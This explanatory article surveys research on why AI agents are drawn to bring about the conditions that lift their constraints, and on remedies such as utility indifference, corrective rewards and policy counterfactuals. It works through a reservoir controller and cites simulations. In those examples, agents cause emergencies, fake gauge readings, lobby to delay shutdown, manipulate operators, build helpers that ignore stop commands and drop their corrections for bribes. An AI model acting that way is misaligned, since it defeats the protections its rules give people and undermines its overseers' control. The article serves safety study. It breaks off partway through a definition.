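# Removing AI incentives to influence the conditions that relax their constraints

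## How an exception to a rule gives an agent a reason to bring it about

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective, usually over many steps. Designers rarely trust the objective to cover everything that matters, so they add constraints, which are rules that forbid certain actions no matter how much those actions would advance the objective. Many constraints have exceptions. A self-driving car must stay off the pavement, but it may mount the kerb if a fire engine behind it needs to pass. The trigger is the condition that lifts the rule, in this case the fire engine's need to pass. An exception state is any state in which the trigger holds and the normally forbidden actions become permissible.

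An agent that benefits from what an exception permits, and can influence the conditions that trigger it, has a reason to make those conditions more likely. The agent is steering when it acts, or declines to act, for that reason. Researchers have proposed several ways to remove this reason. Most come from related problems in AI safety, where an agent might gain by avoiding its own shutdown, tampering with its reward signal or manipulating its users.

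People also bring about exceptions to rules on purpose. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on agents that learn to follow norms, gives the example of the COVID-19 lockdowns, when dog adoptions rose partly because walking a dog was a permitted reason to go out. Alcaraz objects to adopting a dog as a way around the rule, but not to the behavior of people who already owned a dog or wanted one anyway. Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues (2025), in *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "norm avoidance" for keeping to the letter of a norm while defeating its purpose. Logicians who study obligation and permission have discussed such cases since the 1990s. The cases now matter to engineers as well, because designers train agents on rules with exceptions. For instance, AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn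 normative behaviour* (2025) describes methods that teach learning agents conditional obligations and exceptions by penalizing violations.

Some exceptions are easier for an agent to bring about than others. *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions* (2021) includes an exemption for ambulances from a charge for entering a restricted traffic zone, and a driver cannot easily turn a car into an ambulance. It also includes a lockdown rule that lets everybody leave a house that is on fire, which gives an occupant who wants to leave a reason to start a fire.

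### Rules that yield when enough is at stake

Deontology holds that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the better outcome. An absolutist allows no exceptions. A threshold deontologist, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* defines the position, holds that a prohibition applies until the consequences of obeying it become sufficiently dire. For example, one may not torture an innocent person to save two others, but may do so to save a thousand, if the threshold lies somewhere between. The threshold may be fixed, or it may rise with the gravity of the wrong. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro, 2024) explains that designers might want an AI system to follow deontological rules because deontology is popular, has well-developed formal logics, and in many versions strongly prohibits harm. Its strictest versions also forbid killing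 one person to save a million, which is why contemporary deontologists often prefer rules that allow exceptions.

If a rule stops applying once a number is high enough, someone who wants to escape the rule has a reason to raise the number. Alexander, in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), describes the threshold as a certain number of lives at risk, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his objection based on this incentive. Suppose the people in danger are one short of the threshold. It may then be permissible to put one more person in danger, since the whole group, including the newcomer, can now be saved by killing an innocent person. Alexander meant this as a problem for the theory, but an agent that searches for the highest-scoring plan could consider it like any other plan.

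### Why extra permissions attract an optimiser

Expected utility is the standard measure of an uncertain option's value. The utility of an outcome is a number for how good it is under the agent's objective. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. For example, a one-in-ten chance of an outcome worth 50, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of 5.

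For choices that unfold over time the usual model is the Markov decision process. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. A policy π specifies how likely the agent is to take each action in each state. Its expected return is

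J(π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …],

where R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. An optimal policy makes J as large as possible.

Langlois and Everitt represent a constraint as a set of allowed actions, A(s), that depends on the state s. Actions outside the set get probability zero, and the probabilities of the rest scale up to sum to one. A(s) can represent a rule with an exception by omitting the forbidden action in ordinary states and including it in exception states.

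Now take two versions of the same decision process, alike in everything except that the second allows some additional actions in some states. Every policy available in the first is available in the second, because the agent can ignore the additions. The best policy in a larger collection is at least as good as the best in a smaller one. Extra permissions therefore never lower the value of an optimal plan, and they raise it whenever a newly allowed action beats everything the agent could do before. (The argument concerns a single agent that plans optimally. Poor planners can misuse additional options, and in a game against others extra freedom can backfire.)

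The amount by which the additional actions raise the value is the permission gain, g, and it is never negative. What can make an exception state unattractive is the harm that the trigger itself does. Write h for that harm as the agent's objective counts it, the recorded harm, which may be less than the true harm. If an exception state and an ordinary state are otherwise alike, the agent is better off by g − h in the exception state. A step that raises the probability of the trigger by Δp at a cost c is then worth taking when

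Δp × (g − h) > c.

This incentive arises in a reinforcement learning example from Neufeld and colleagues, which Alcaraz retells. A "vegan" Pac-Man may not eat ghosts, except for an orange ghost right beside it, which it may eat in self-defence. Eating ghosts earns points, and the agent gives up little by standing beside an orange one, so g exceeds h. The agent therefore gains by approaching orange ghosts, even though the exception was meant to protect it from them.

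Langlois and Everitt call the general tendency an adversarial state incentive. A learning algorithm has one if it prefers policies that direct the environment towards states where interference with its actions is less constraining. Their examples are hiding from oversight and disabling an off switch in advance. Applying the term to a rule's built-in exceptions is a small inference from their definition, since the agent is less constrained in a state where an exception applies.

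### A reservoir controller

The following example comes from no published source, and its numbers are arbitrary. An automated controller operates the gates of a reservoir. It may not flood the farmland downstream unless the water passes an emergency mark. An ordinary release scores 10. Flooding the farmland empties the reservoir faster and scores 20. The score does not include the farmers' losses, because the constraint is meant to protect the farmers. An emergency subtracts h from the score.

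Before the release, the controller makes one choice. It can let water out early, carry on as usual or hold water back, and its choice changes the chance of an emergency.

| First step | Cost | Chance of emergency | Expected utility with the exception | Expected utility if flooding stayed forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release early | 1 | 0.02 | 9.2 − 0.02h | 9 − 0.02h |
| Carry on | 0 | 0.10 | 11 − 0.10h | 10 − 0.10h |
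| Hold back | 1 | 0.90 | 18 − 0.90h | 9 − 0.90h |

The emergencies are nested, meaning that any that occurs after an early release would also have occurred after carrying on, and any that occurs after carrying on would also have occurred after holding water back. Of 100 equally likely seasons of weather, 2 bring an emergency whatever the controller does, 8 bring one unless the controller releases water early, 80 bring one only if it holds water back, and 10 are safe whatever it does. Because of this nesting, we can ask whether a different first step would have avoided a particular emergency.

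The permission gain is 20 − 10 = 10, so each emergency changes the controller's score by 10 − h. Compared with carrying on, holding water back lowers the score by 1 and raises the probability of an emergency by 0.80. This improves the expected score when 0.80 × (10 − h) > 1, which means h is below 8.75. Releasing water early also lowers the score by 1, but it reduces the probability of an emergency by 0.08. This improves the expected score when 0.08 × (h − 10) > 1, which means h is above 22.5. Between 8.75 and 22.5 the controller carries on, and at either boundary carrying on ties with the neighbouring choice.

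The last column of the table shows how much of this is due to the exception. If flooding stayed forbidden even in an emergency, holding water back would never benefit the controller, and it would release water early when 0.08 × h exceeded 1, which happens above h = 12.5. The exception raises that threshold by 10, the full permission gain. It therefore creates a motive to cause emergencies when the recorded harm is low and weakens the motive to prevent them when the recorded harm is moderate.

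The outcome is much worse when the objective records less harm than an emergency really does. Suppose the true harm is 50, but the objective records 5. Holding back scores 13.5, carrying on 10.5 and releasing early 9.1, so the controller holds back and produces an emergency in 90 seasons out of 100. If the objective recorded the full 50, the controller would release early, and there would be an emergency in only 2 seasons out of 100. Recording the full harm or having no exception would deal with this case, but each has drawbacks.

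Alcaraz tested similar incentives on six small decision problems. In one, a tram may break the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. It can leave on time and arrive on time without speeding, but it earns more by lingering at the stop to collect more passengers, which makes it late enough to speed. In another, an agent on a smart grid may buy from the national supply only if it has drawn less than its optimal amount from a shared pool, so it deliberately draws slightly too little, then buys and stores energy before prices rise. The policy that maximised reward behaved as Alcaraz intended in one of the six problems, where the only road was blocked by an obstacle that the agent had not put there.

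In only one of the five failures, the tram case just described, did the reward-maximising policy create its own excuse. In three others, including the smart grid case, it broke the rule outright instead of using the exception. In the remaining case, it drove on the pavement past an obstacle it had not caused, although a legal detour existed. Where several paths tied for reward, Alcaraz listed the worst, so for some of the outright violations, a path that brought about the exception may have earned the same reward. An agent that can break a rule does not need an exception to it. The reservoir controller steers towards the exception because the constraint does bind it, and better enforcement of the rule would not remove its motive.

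### Causing, failing to prevent, and falsifying

An agent can steer by causing the trigger, as when the controller holds water back, or by not doing something that would have prevented it. When h is between 12.5 and 22.5, the controller carries on, although it would have released water early if flooding had stayed forbidden. That choice leads to eight emergencies in every 100 seasons, and an inspector would find no act that caused them. When h is below 12.5, the same conduct is not steering, because the controller would have carried on anyway to save the cost of an early release.

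Many deontologists draw a moral line between these two forms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the doctrine of doing and allowing holds that one may not cause a death but may sometimes fail to prevent one if the consequences are good enough. Critics reply that failing to prevent an easily preventable death is just as blameworthy. Expected utility doesn't distinguish between the two, since it depends only on the probability and utility of each outcome. Alcaraz's definition of responsibility is closer to the critics' view. It holds an agent responsible for lifting a norm if its action makes that outcome more likely than some other available action would. By this test the controller is responsible every time it carries on, because an early release was available, even at values of h where the exception had no influence on its choice. The test therefore covers all the omissions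 that matter, but also many innocent ones.

The remaining form is falsifying the evidence. In practice, the controller's permission to flood depends on a gauge, which can be wrong. Suppose the controller can make the gauge show an emergency in a season that has none. It can then replace an ordinary release worth 10 with a flooding worth 20, without losing h from its score, because nothing has gone wrong with the reservoir. This raises the total score whenever corrupting the gauge takes less than 10 off it, however large h is. Even with h at 100, the best plan is then to release early, keep the reservoir safe, and fake the emergency. Raising h, the recorded harm, discourages the other two forms but not this one. If the objective instead subtracts h whenever the gauge shows an emergency, a fake emergency lowers the score as much as a real one, but a controller with h above 10 then has a reason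 to hide real emergencies.

In human institutions, a similar problem can arise without tampering. Wonnell (2011) argues in *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency* that constraints with thresholds are open to political abuse because they leave so much latitude in deciding which actions a constraint covers and at what point it gives way. An official who wants the exception can argue that the threshold has already been met. Wonnell is concerned with public decision-making, but an AI agent whose permissions depend on someone's judgement of the situation could have a similar interest in shaping that judgement.

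Two questions apply to every proposed remedy: whether it removes the value of steering in all three forms or only in some, and whether it preserves the agent's motive to prevent real emergencies. The second is easy to neglect. A controller that no longer cared whether emergencies occurred would not accept any loss to hold water back, but it also wouldn't accept any loss to release water early, whatever the harm.

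## Compensating the agent so that the exception gains it nothing

The reservoir controller holds water back because an emergency is worth 10 − h more to it than an ordinary season. Designers could keep the permission and adjust the controller's score to remove that difference. Methods that do this are called utility indifference. All applications to exceptions below, including all the reservoir figures, are inferred from work on shutdown buttons and changes of goal.

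### Equalising value across an event

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined people who guard an AI with explosives and a detonator. An AI that prefers not to be destroyed has a reason to seize the detonator before it does anything else. If it valued destruction and success equally, it would most likely leave the detonator alone even when it misbehaved, because seizing it would add a step that could fail. Designers could give the AI these preferences without understanding its goals, as long as they could read and edit its utility function.

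Let u be that utility function, and let X be an event that occurs with probability p. Armstrong sorts the worlds in which X might occur into classes, so that all the worlds in a class share the same history up to X. Take one class, E. It splits into E1, the worlds where X occurs, and E0, the worlds where it does not. Write U(E1) and U(E0) for the average utility of each part, weighted by probability. The new utility function v is

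v = u in E0, and v = u − U(E1) + U(E0) in E1.

In worlds where X never comes up, v equals u.

The average of v over E0 is U(E0), because the correction leaves E0 unchanged. The average of v over E1 is U(E1) − U(E1) + U(E0), which is also U(E0). The expected value of v across the class is therefore p × U(E0) + (1 − p) × U(E0) = U(E0), which doesn't depend on p, so an agent that maximises v will give up nothing to make X more or less likely. Once X has occurred, the correction adds the same number to every world in E1, so the agent ranks its remaining options as it would under u.

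Armstrong wanted X to be a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, so that its probability would stay constant whatever the agent did and the averages would stay defined. If the agent worked out beforehand that X was certain, E0 would have probability zero, and computing the average U(E0) would mean dividing zero by zero.

A trigger is rarely like that. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) call an event riggable if its probability depends on the agent's policy, and the reservoir emergency is riggable. One of their methods, a separate remedy, replaces such an event with what would have happened under a default policy. Suppose designers apply Armstrong's formula anyway, with the emergency as X. After a first step that lowers the score by c, an ordinary season scores 10 − c and an emergency scores 20 − h − c. The correction sets both to 10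 − c, which removes the harm h from the score along with the gain. Carrying on now scores 10 and each alternative scores 9, whatever the value of h. The controller therefore always carries on, and 10 seasons in 100 bring an emergency. Without the correction, it would have released water early when h was 50.

The result improves if X is the granting of permission. Suppose an emergency lifts the ban on flooding only when a random device, which the controller cannot influence, also comes up "yes", as it does 99 times in 100. All the worlds in a class now share the emergency, since it belongs to their history. The controller scores 20 − h − c with permission and 10 − h − c without it. The correction sets both scores to 10 − h − c, which removes the gain but not the harm. However, in one real emergency out of 100, the controller is forbidden to flood when it should.

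### A payment at the change of regime

Armstrong and O'Rourke get the same effect without a random device. Their example is a robot at a concert venue that hands out wristbands to adults at the door and later serves drinks to people who wear them. The robot loses a point if it asks for identification. A human checks one guest in a hundred, and the robot also loses a point if the human finds that it judged wrongly. Later it earns a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Guests look their age two times in three. If the robot gives wristbands only to people who look adult, it expects 149/300 of a point per guest, about 0.50. It expects 0.99 if it gives everybody a wristband, so it does that. The wristband works much like a trigger, because it makes serving a drink acceptable and the robot controls who gets one.

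Their remedy is a corrective reward. Let R be the reward function before a change of regime and R′ the one after it, and let s be the history up to the moment just after the change. V\*(R, s) is the most that any policy could be expected to earn under R, given s. V(R′, s) is what the agent expects to earn under R′ with its own policy. At the change, the agent receives a single payment of

C = V\*(R, s) − V(R′, s).

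They prove that such an agent acts optimally for R before the change and optimally for R′ afterwards. After the change, the payment is already fixed, so the agent has only R′ left to maximise. Before the change, the agent expects R′ plus the payment, which comes to V(R′, s) + V\*(R, s) − V(R′, s). The two R′ terms cancel, leaving the average of V\*(R, s) over the situations the agent might reach, which the agent maximises by pursuing R. With this payment, the robot gives wristbands only to guests who look adult, and still serves everyone who wears one.

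In the reservoir, let R be the score with flooding forbidden and R′ the score with flooding allowed. The permission gain is 10, so the compensation in an emergency is −10. The controller loses 10, gains 20 by flooding, and ends with 10 − h. Its expected scores are the same as if flooding stayed forbidden, even though it floods in an emergency. It never holds water back, and it releases water early whenever h is above 12.5. The table shows its choice and the number of emergencies in 100 seasons.

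| Recorded harm h | No compensation | Value equalised across the emergency | Corrective reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Hold back: 90 | Carry on: 10 | Carry on: 10 |
| 15 | Carry on: 10 | Carry on: 10 | Release early: 2 |
| 50 | Release early: 2 | Carry on: 10 | Release early: 2 |

The corrective reward removes the incentive to steer by omission, the case in the middle row. It also removes the incentive to falsify the gauge, provided the reward applies whenever the controller's permissions change, whether or not the emergency is real. The controller then gains 10 and loses 10 by faking an emergency. The reward can't make up for a harm that the objective understates. If the objective records a harm of 50 as 5, the controller still carries on.

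The theorem covers a single change, but most exceptions end, so they involve two. Once the emergency has begun, the controller has already taken its loss and pursues R′. If a longer emergency would let it flood again next month, it has a reason to prolong the emergency. Designers would need to compensate it again when the ordinary rules return, by an amount equal to what the lost permission would still have been worth.

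### Who works out the payment

A flat charge of 10 would work for the reservoir, because its permission gain is known. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) shows how exact such a charge has to be. Its simulated agent runs a car factory and earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car, until people press a button that changes the reward for a petrol car to −2. They will press it after the sixth step unless the agent diverts part of its production to lobbying. The agent lobbies for a delay, and with enough lobbying power it postpones the press for the whole run. Holtman tried to remove the motive by raising the reward for electric cars after the press. At 1.5 the agent lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one. It refrained from lobbying only at 2.0, which made production equally profitable before and after the press.

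Holtman therefore has the agent calculate its own compensation when people press the button, using a formula of the same form as Armstrong and O'Rourke's. The compensated agent did no lobbying at any of the five levels of lobbying power he compared, and it switched to electric cars as soon as the button was pressed. Since the time of the press depends on the agent, this case is closer to a trigger than to a change at a fixed time. Because the agent calculates the compensation, the amount is only as accurate as the agent's estimates. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that when the agent's model of the world is wrong, designers have to apply these methods in that model rather than in the true one.

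Small errors in the compensation may be tolerable. If it falls short of the permission gain by d, the controller benefits from holding back only when 0.80 × (d − h) exceeds 1. Even with no recorded harm (h = 0), d must exceed 1.25. An easier way to cause emergencies would shrink that margin.

### Improbable luck and bad bets

Researchers judge these designs against the standard set in *Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues. A corrigible agent does not resist correction by the people responsible for it. Holtman restates the paper's five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent must have an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button, no incentive to prevent the press, and no incentive to cause it. Any helpers or successors it builds must also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, it should pursue its normal goal. An incentive to cause the press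 is the counterpart of steering. Soares and colleagues proved that the designs they considered, including utility indifference, failed the requirement about helpers and successors, and concluded that the problem was wide open.

In their version of utility indifference, the agent chooses its first action to maximise its normal objective, conditional on no shutdown instruction arriving, as Carey and Everitt (2023) explain in *Human Control*. In effect, it plans as though the instruction could not come. Armstrong's version instead compares worlds with the same history up to the event.

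Benja Fallenstein described the consequence in 2014, in an objection known as the infinite improbability drive, which Armstrong and O'Rourke cite. An agent could buy a lottery ticket and build a device that presses the agent's shutdown button unless the ticket wins. The ticket then wins in every world without a shutdown, so an agent that averages over only those worlds will treat the ticket as certain to win. A reservoir controller with this flaw would overvalue anything that is beneficial in dry years, since years without an emergency tend to be dry.

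As Fallenstein accepted, Armstrong's version avoids this problem as long as the agent cannot influence the chance event. The corrective reward also avoids it, because it compares the two regimes from the same situation. If the agent has lost the lottery, both of the values being subtracted reflect that loss.

Fallenstein's further point is harder to answer. Even with a true chance event, the agent acts on probabilities it knows to be wrong, and other people can exploit that. In his example, the event that blocks the shutdown signal has a probability of one in 10¹⁰⁰. The agent makes sure that someone presses its button, then bets everything it owns that the event will happen, and loses it all.

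Such a bet could also restore the incentive to steer. In the reservoir example with the random device, suppose an outsider offers the controller B points if the device refuses permission during an emergency, in return for some forfeit if the device grants it. The device refuses once in 100 times, but the corrected score values every emergency as though permission had been refused, so the controller counts the B points as certain. An emergency is now worth B − h more to it than an ordinary season, and when that exceeds 1.25, the controller holds water back to cause one. The corrective reward is open to a similar bet on whether the controller will flood, because it values an emergency as though the controller would not. A controller that only opens and closes gates is unlikely to be offered such a bet. For an agent that trades or signs contracts, the designers would have to rule out bets on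 its own permissions, which many ordinary contracts could contain.

### When a small gain breaks the tie

An indifferent agent has no preference between two options, so any other consideration can decide its choice. Carey (2017) shows this with a small game in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. A robot has a one-in-ten chance of having a faulty reward function, and in half of those cases the fault leads to a loss of 50 unless a human can shut the robot down. The robot obeys shutdown orders in one state, the button state. If it shuts down there, it receives the reward it would have expected from continuing from that state. It can also take a detour that avoids the button state.

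The robot goes to the button state and shuts down when told if the detour would leave it slightly worse off, but it takes the detour if that would leave it slightly better off. In the second case, the rare loss outweighs everything else in the game, and no human strategy gives a positive expected result. Carey considers this case just as realistic as the first, since the robot might find another use for the parts of its shutdown button.

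Designers could raise the compensating reward to match what the robot would get by avoiding shutdown entirely. The robot would then be indifferent between shutting down and avoiding it, and Carey objects that its choice would often be undefined. Letting the human break ties doesn't help much, because the robot would have to ask the human whenever its actions could affect the chance of a shutdown, which would leave little point in giving it autonomy.

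A controller that avoids an exception state stays under the ordinary rule, which is usually safer than a robot avoiding its off switch. Designers should worry more about the controller getting the same permission by another route. Suppose the reservoir's operator can also waive the ban by telephone, but the compensation applies only when water passes the emergency mark. A waiver is then worth the full 10 to the controller, so it has a reason to talk the operator into one.

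Holtman gave his compensated agent two extra actions, one that pressed the button and one that disabled it, and varied how each affected that step's car production. When either action cut production by 1 per cent, the agent used neither. When production was unaffected, the agent was indifferent between pressing the button, disabling it and doing neither. When either action raised production by 1 per cent, the agent always did one or the other. The compensation cancels only what the agent would gain from the change of regime, so any incentives already in the base reward remain.

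The same would happen at the reservoir if deep water drove a turbine, so that holding water back earned 2 points from electricity instead of losing 1. The corrected controller would then hold water back whenever h was below 2.5, even if flooding were forbidden in all circumstances.

Holtman's answer is to make interference take a lot of resources. In one of his designs, the agent keeps its normal goal only while an operations centre keeps sending it messages signed with a secret key. To disable the button, the agent would have to crack the encryption or break into the centre. He argues that an agent will not do this if it can use the same resources to make cars. That seems right for a purpose-built button. Triggers such as floods, price spikes and staff shortages are different, because an agent's ordinary work may affect them without using any extra resources.

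### What indifference takes for granted

Carey and Everitt asked when utility indifference would actually keep a human in control. Their Proposition 16 gives four conditions that are jointly sufficient:

- The agent's best plan for its normal objective, given that no shutdown request comes, leaves the human vigilant, meaning that the human asks for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than stopping.
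- Any such plan leaves the agent able to obey.
- Every instruction has some chance of being given, whatever the agent does.
- Shutting down never leaves the human worse off, on average, than a neutral baseline.

Even then the guarantee is a weak one, since it covers only instructions that the human in fact gives.

The condition about vigilance matters most, and Carey and Everitt give a counterexample in which it fails. An AI can manipulate its operator, who is equally likely to prefer that it shut down or that it continue. A manipulated operator may fail to ask for shutdown when it is needed. The AI's normal objective rewards manipulation, so the utility-indifferent AI manipulates the operator and then faithfully follows whatever instruction it gets. The operator's expected utility is −1/4, whereas an immediate shutdown would have given 0. An agent whose exception depends on a person declaring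 an emergency could fail in the same way, because its ordinary work may leave that person misinformed even though the agent gains nothing from the declaration.

The condition about being able to obey concerns subagents, the helpers that an agent builds or hires. Carey and Everitt observe that a utility-indifferent agent does not prepare for a shutdown instruction, and so may build helpers that will ignore one. They give no worked example, but Holtman does. His factory agent can add a second petrol line, run by either a helper that stops on command or one that never stops, for the same price. The uncompensated agent chooses the helper that stops, because it foresees the penalty for making petrol cars after people press the button. The compensated agent is indifferent between the two. In another run, the compensated agent would not give up a single car to save the equipment it needed to make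 electric cars. It lost that equipment four steps after the button press and produced nothing from then on.

Holtman fixed both faults by adding a penalty of 10,000 for every step in which the agent could no longer do a minimum of useful work under the new goal. The agent then protected its equipment and chose the helper that could stop. The fix works only for what the new goal measures, so it would not cover a helper that made petrol engines but never whole cars.

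A reservoir controller with a corrective reward would show similar neglect. It has no reason to maintain a sluice that it may open only in an emergency, because it values emergencies as though the sluice had to stay shut. Its designers would have to arrange for the upkeep separately, or the permission to open the sluice might be useless in a real flood.

### Whether the agent will keep its compensation

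Before the change of regime, the agent values everything that comes after it at V\*(R, s). That value depends on the situation at the change, and nothing the agent does later can alter it. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that the agent would therefore neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting the corrective reward. This means it has no reason to protect the corrective reward from a software fault or a careless engineer.

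They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new regime, (1 − ε) × V(R′, s) for some small ε, so that the agent keeps a small stake in what follows the change. At the reservoir, an ε of 0.01 would leave the controller 0.2 points better off per emergency, far below the 1.25 at which holding back becomes worthwhile. With an ε above 0.0625, the controller would steer again if the objective recorded no harm. Holtman tried something similar by applying 90 per cent of his correction. His agent then built the helper that could stop, but it also did a little lobbying.

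Armstrong expected an agent that rewrites its own utility function to choose another indifferent one, unless it had a special reason not to, such as a rival who threatens to destroy indifferent agents. He admitted that this was not guaranteed, so he suggested that designers compare the average value with X and without it over any group of histories that they can tell apart. The two averages should be equal, and a difference would show that the agent no longer had the correction.

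Holtman disputes the pessimistic view. He attributes part of Soares and colleagues' negative result to a model that places the reward function outside the world, where nothing can damage it and an agent has no reason to defend it. In his own model, the reward function is part of the world, and the agent uses its current reward function to judge any altered successor. The agent then refuses changes that would make the successor behave in ways that score worse.

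The two positions are consistent because they apply at different times. Suppose the reservoir controller, with h at 5, could delete its compensation before the first step. Its successor would then hold water back, which the present controller values at 4.5, compared with 9.5 for keeping the compensation. It would lose 5 points by deleting it, so it has reason to refuse. After the first step, only the weather matters, and the controller loses nothing by deleting the compensation. The agent therefore defends its compensation only to the extent that losing it would harm the ordinary objective in the meantime.

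A small bribe can be enough to make an agent drop the correction. Holtman had an outsider offer his agent free petrol cars to do so. It turned down four cars but accepted six, and its successor immediately resumed lobbying. When he added a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, the bribe had to exceed 5,000 cars. But too large a penalty would lead an agent to devote excessive resources to guarding its reward function against remote hazards such as meteorites. It would also make the agent easy to extort, since someone who demanded two cars and threatened to alter the function would get them even if the threat was barely credible.

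## Judging the trigger by what would have happened without the agent

Compensation lets the agent influence the trigger but cancels what the agent would gain by doing so. Designers could instead make permission depend on something the agent cannot influence. For example, the reservoir controller might be allowed to flood the farmland only if an operator running the reservoir in the usual way would also have faced an emergency that season.

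### Events that an agent can rig

Armstrong and O'Rourke define whether an event X is riggable using an indicator, which gives each complete history the probability that X happened in it. Partway through a history, the agent has only an expected value for the indicator. X is unriggable if that expected value is always the same, whichever policy the agent follows from there.

A coin toss that the agent can see but not touch is unriggable. In a riggable example from *Learning and manipulating learning*, someone flips a coin and leaves it on a rock, where the agent can turn it over before the final reading. The agent starts at even odds and updates on the side it last saw, so it appears to be learning even if it has chosen the result by turning the coin over.

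The robot can also rig the wristband at the concert venue, because it decides who gets one. By Armstrong and O'Rourke's figures, if it gives wristbands to everybody instead of only to guests who look adult, it loses an extra 1/600 of a point per guest in penalties and gains almost half a point more from drinks.

### Asking what a default policy would have led to

Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy, the policy counterfactual, replaces X with another event, Y: X would have happened if the agent had followed a default policy π₀ from the start. Given the history h so far, the probability of Y is

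P(Y | h) = Σₛ P(s | h) × P(X | s, π₀),

where the sum runs over the possible starting states s. The second factor is the probability that X occurs if the world starts in s and π₀ chooses every action. The agent's real actions don't enter into it. The first factor is the agent's belief about how the world started. The agent can make this belief more accurate by gathering evidence, but it cannot expect the evidence to point one way rather than the other. Y is therefore unriggable, which is their Theorem 7.

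Armstrong and O'Rourke choose a default policy in which the robot always asks for identification. The robot would lose a point each time it asked, but it never has to follow this policy. Under the policy, a guest would have a wristband only if they were an adult, so Y in effect means that the guest is an adult. The robot earns a point for serving someone for whom Y holds and loses a point for serving anyone else, so giving a minor a wristband no longer makes the drink worth a point. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes to be adults.

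However, the real wristband no longer affects whom the robot serves. Suppose a manager dislikes the robot's behavior and takes the wristbands away from a table of adults. The manager would have had no reason to do this under the default policy, so Y still holds and the robot keeps serving them. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that the policy counterfactual is unsuitable when humans want to control the agent through X itself.

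### The reservoir under a counterfactual trigger

The application to the reservoir is inferred from their method. The season's weather has to be part of the starting state, because the formula averages over anything random that happens later. The default policy here is to carry on as usual, so Y holds in 10 seasons out of 100. Two of these bring an emergency whatever the controller does, and the other 8 bring one unless it releases water early. The table gives the controller's expected utility under three rules for when it is allowed to flood.

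| First step | Flood in any emergency | Flood if Y holds | Flood if Y holds and there is an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release early | 9.2 − 0.02h | 10 − 0.02h | 9.2 − 0.02h |
| Carry on | 11 − 0.10h | 11 − 0.10h | 11 − 0.10h |
| Hold back | 18 − 0.90h | 10 − 0.90h | 10 − 0.90h |

If permission depends on Y alone, holding water back scores at least 1 point less than carrying on, for any h. The controller also regains its full incentive for prevention, so it releases water early when h is above 12.5, as it would under an absolute ban or a corrective reward.

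The drawback is that the controller keeps its permission after averting an emergency. An early release averts an emergency in 8 seasons out of 100. In those seasons, the controller still floods the farmland and destroys the farmers' crops, because flooding scores more than an ordinary release.

Designers could require both Y and a real emergency. The controller could then no longer flood in a season without an emergency, and it would still gain nothing by causing one. But it would lose its permission whenever it averted an emergency, so it would again have a motive to let emergencies happen. It would release early only when h is above 22.5, as under the original exception. Between 12.5 and 22.5, it would let 8 emergencies happen that it would have prevented under Y alone.

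The two rules also differ in whether they reward faking the gauge reading. If permission depends only on Y, the controller gains nothing by faking it, provided the default policy does not include faking. Under the combined rule, the controller gains 10 points by faking an emergency in each of the 8 seasons when Y holds but an early release has kept the water down. If faking loses no points and h is above 12.5, the controller's best plan is to prevent the emergency and then fake it.

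Under both rules, the controller also remains bound in an emergency that it caused by accident. Suppose it holds water back because it misread a forecast, and in 80 seasons out of 100 this causes an emergency that the default policy would have avoided. Y is false in those seasons, so the controller may not flood, even if flooding is the only way to save the dam. If a gate jams by itself and an emergency follows, the controller keeps its permission to flood, because the gate would have jammed under the default policy too.

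### Choosing the default policy

When the rule depends only on Y, the default policy affects how often the controller may flood but not the controller's first step, because nothing the controller does changes Y. Whether the method works under the combined rule depends on the default policy.

| Default policy | Seasons in which Y holds | First step if permission requires Y and an emergency |
|---|---|---|
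| Release early | 2 | Release early above h = 12.5, otherwise carry on |
| Carry on | 10 | Release early above h = 22.5, otherwise carry on |
| Hold back | 90 | Hold back below h = 8.75, release early above 22.5, otherwise carry on |

If the default is to hold back, every emergency the controller could cause would also have happened under the default policy. The combined rule is then the same as the original exception, so the controller again has its full incentive to cause emergencies.

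A designer could make this mistake by choosing inaction as the default because it seems neutral. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the counterfactual method with an agent told to maximise the reward that would have been written in an envelope if nobody had turned the agent on. Being off is harmless for an agent that can only influence the message. But if an agent controls a reservoir's gates, switching it off may leave them closed while the water rises.

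The most careful default policy does best. If the default is to release early, Y holds only in the 2 seasons whose emergencies nobody could have prevented. Also requiring a real emergency changes nothing, because one occurs in those seasons anyway. The controller cannot flood after averting an emergency, and it has its full motive to prevent emergencies.

This result depends on the emergencies being nested. If an early release could itself cause an emergency in some seasons, Y would hold in those seasons too, and the controller could avert that emergency by carrying on but would lose its permission. The careful default also makes the rule harsher. If the objective records a harm of 5 when the true harm is 50, the controller carries on, faces 10 emergencies in 100 seasons, and is allowed to flood in only 2 of them.

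### Keeping the real trigger in charge

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second method, the causal counterfactual, leaves permission with the real trigger. Let R₁ be the reward that should apply when X happens and R₀ the reward that should apply when it doesn't. The agent maximises

I(Y₁) × R₁ + I(Y₀) × R₀,

where I stands for an event's indicator. The unriggable events Y₁ and Y₀ stand in for "X happens" and "X does not happen". Their Definition 10 sets three further conditions:

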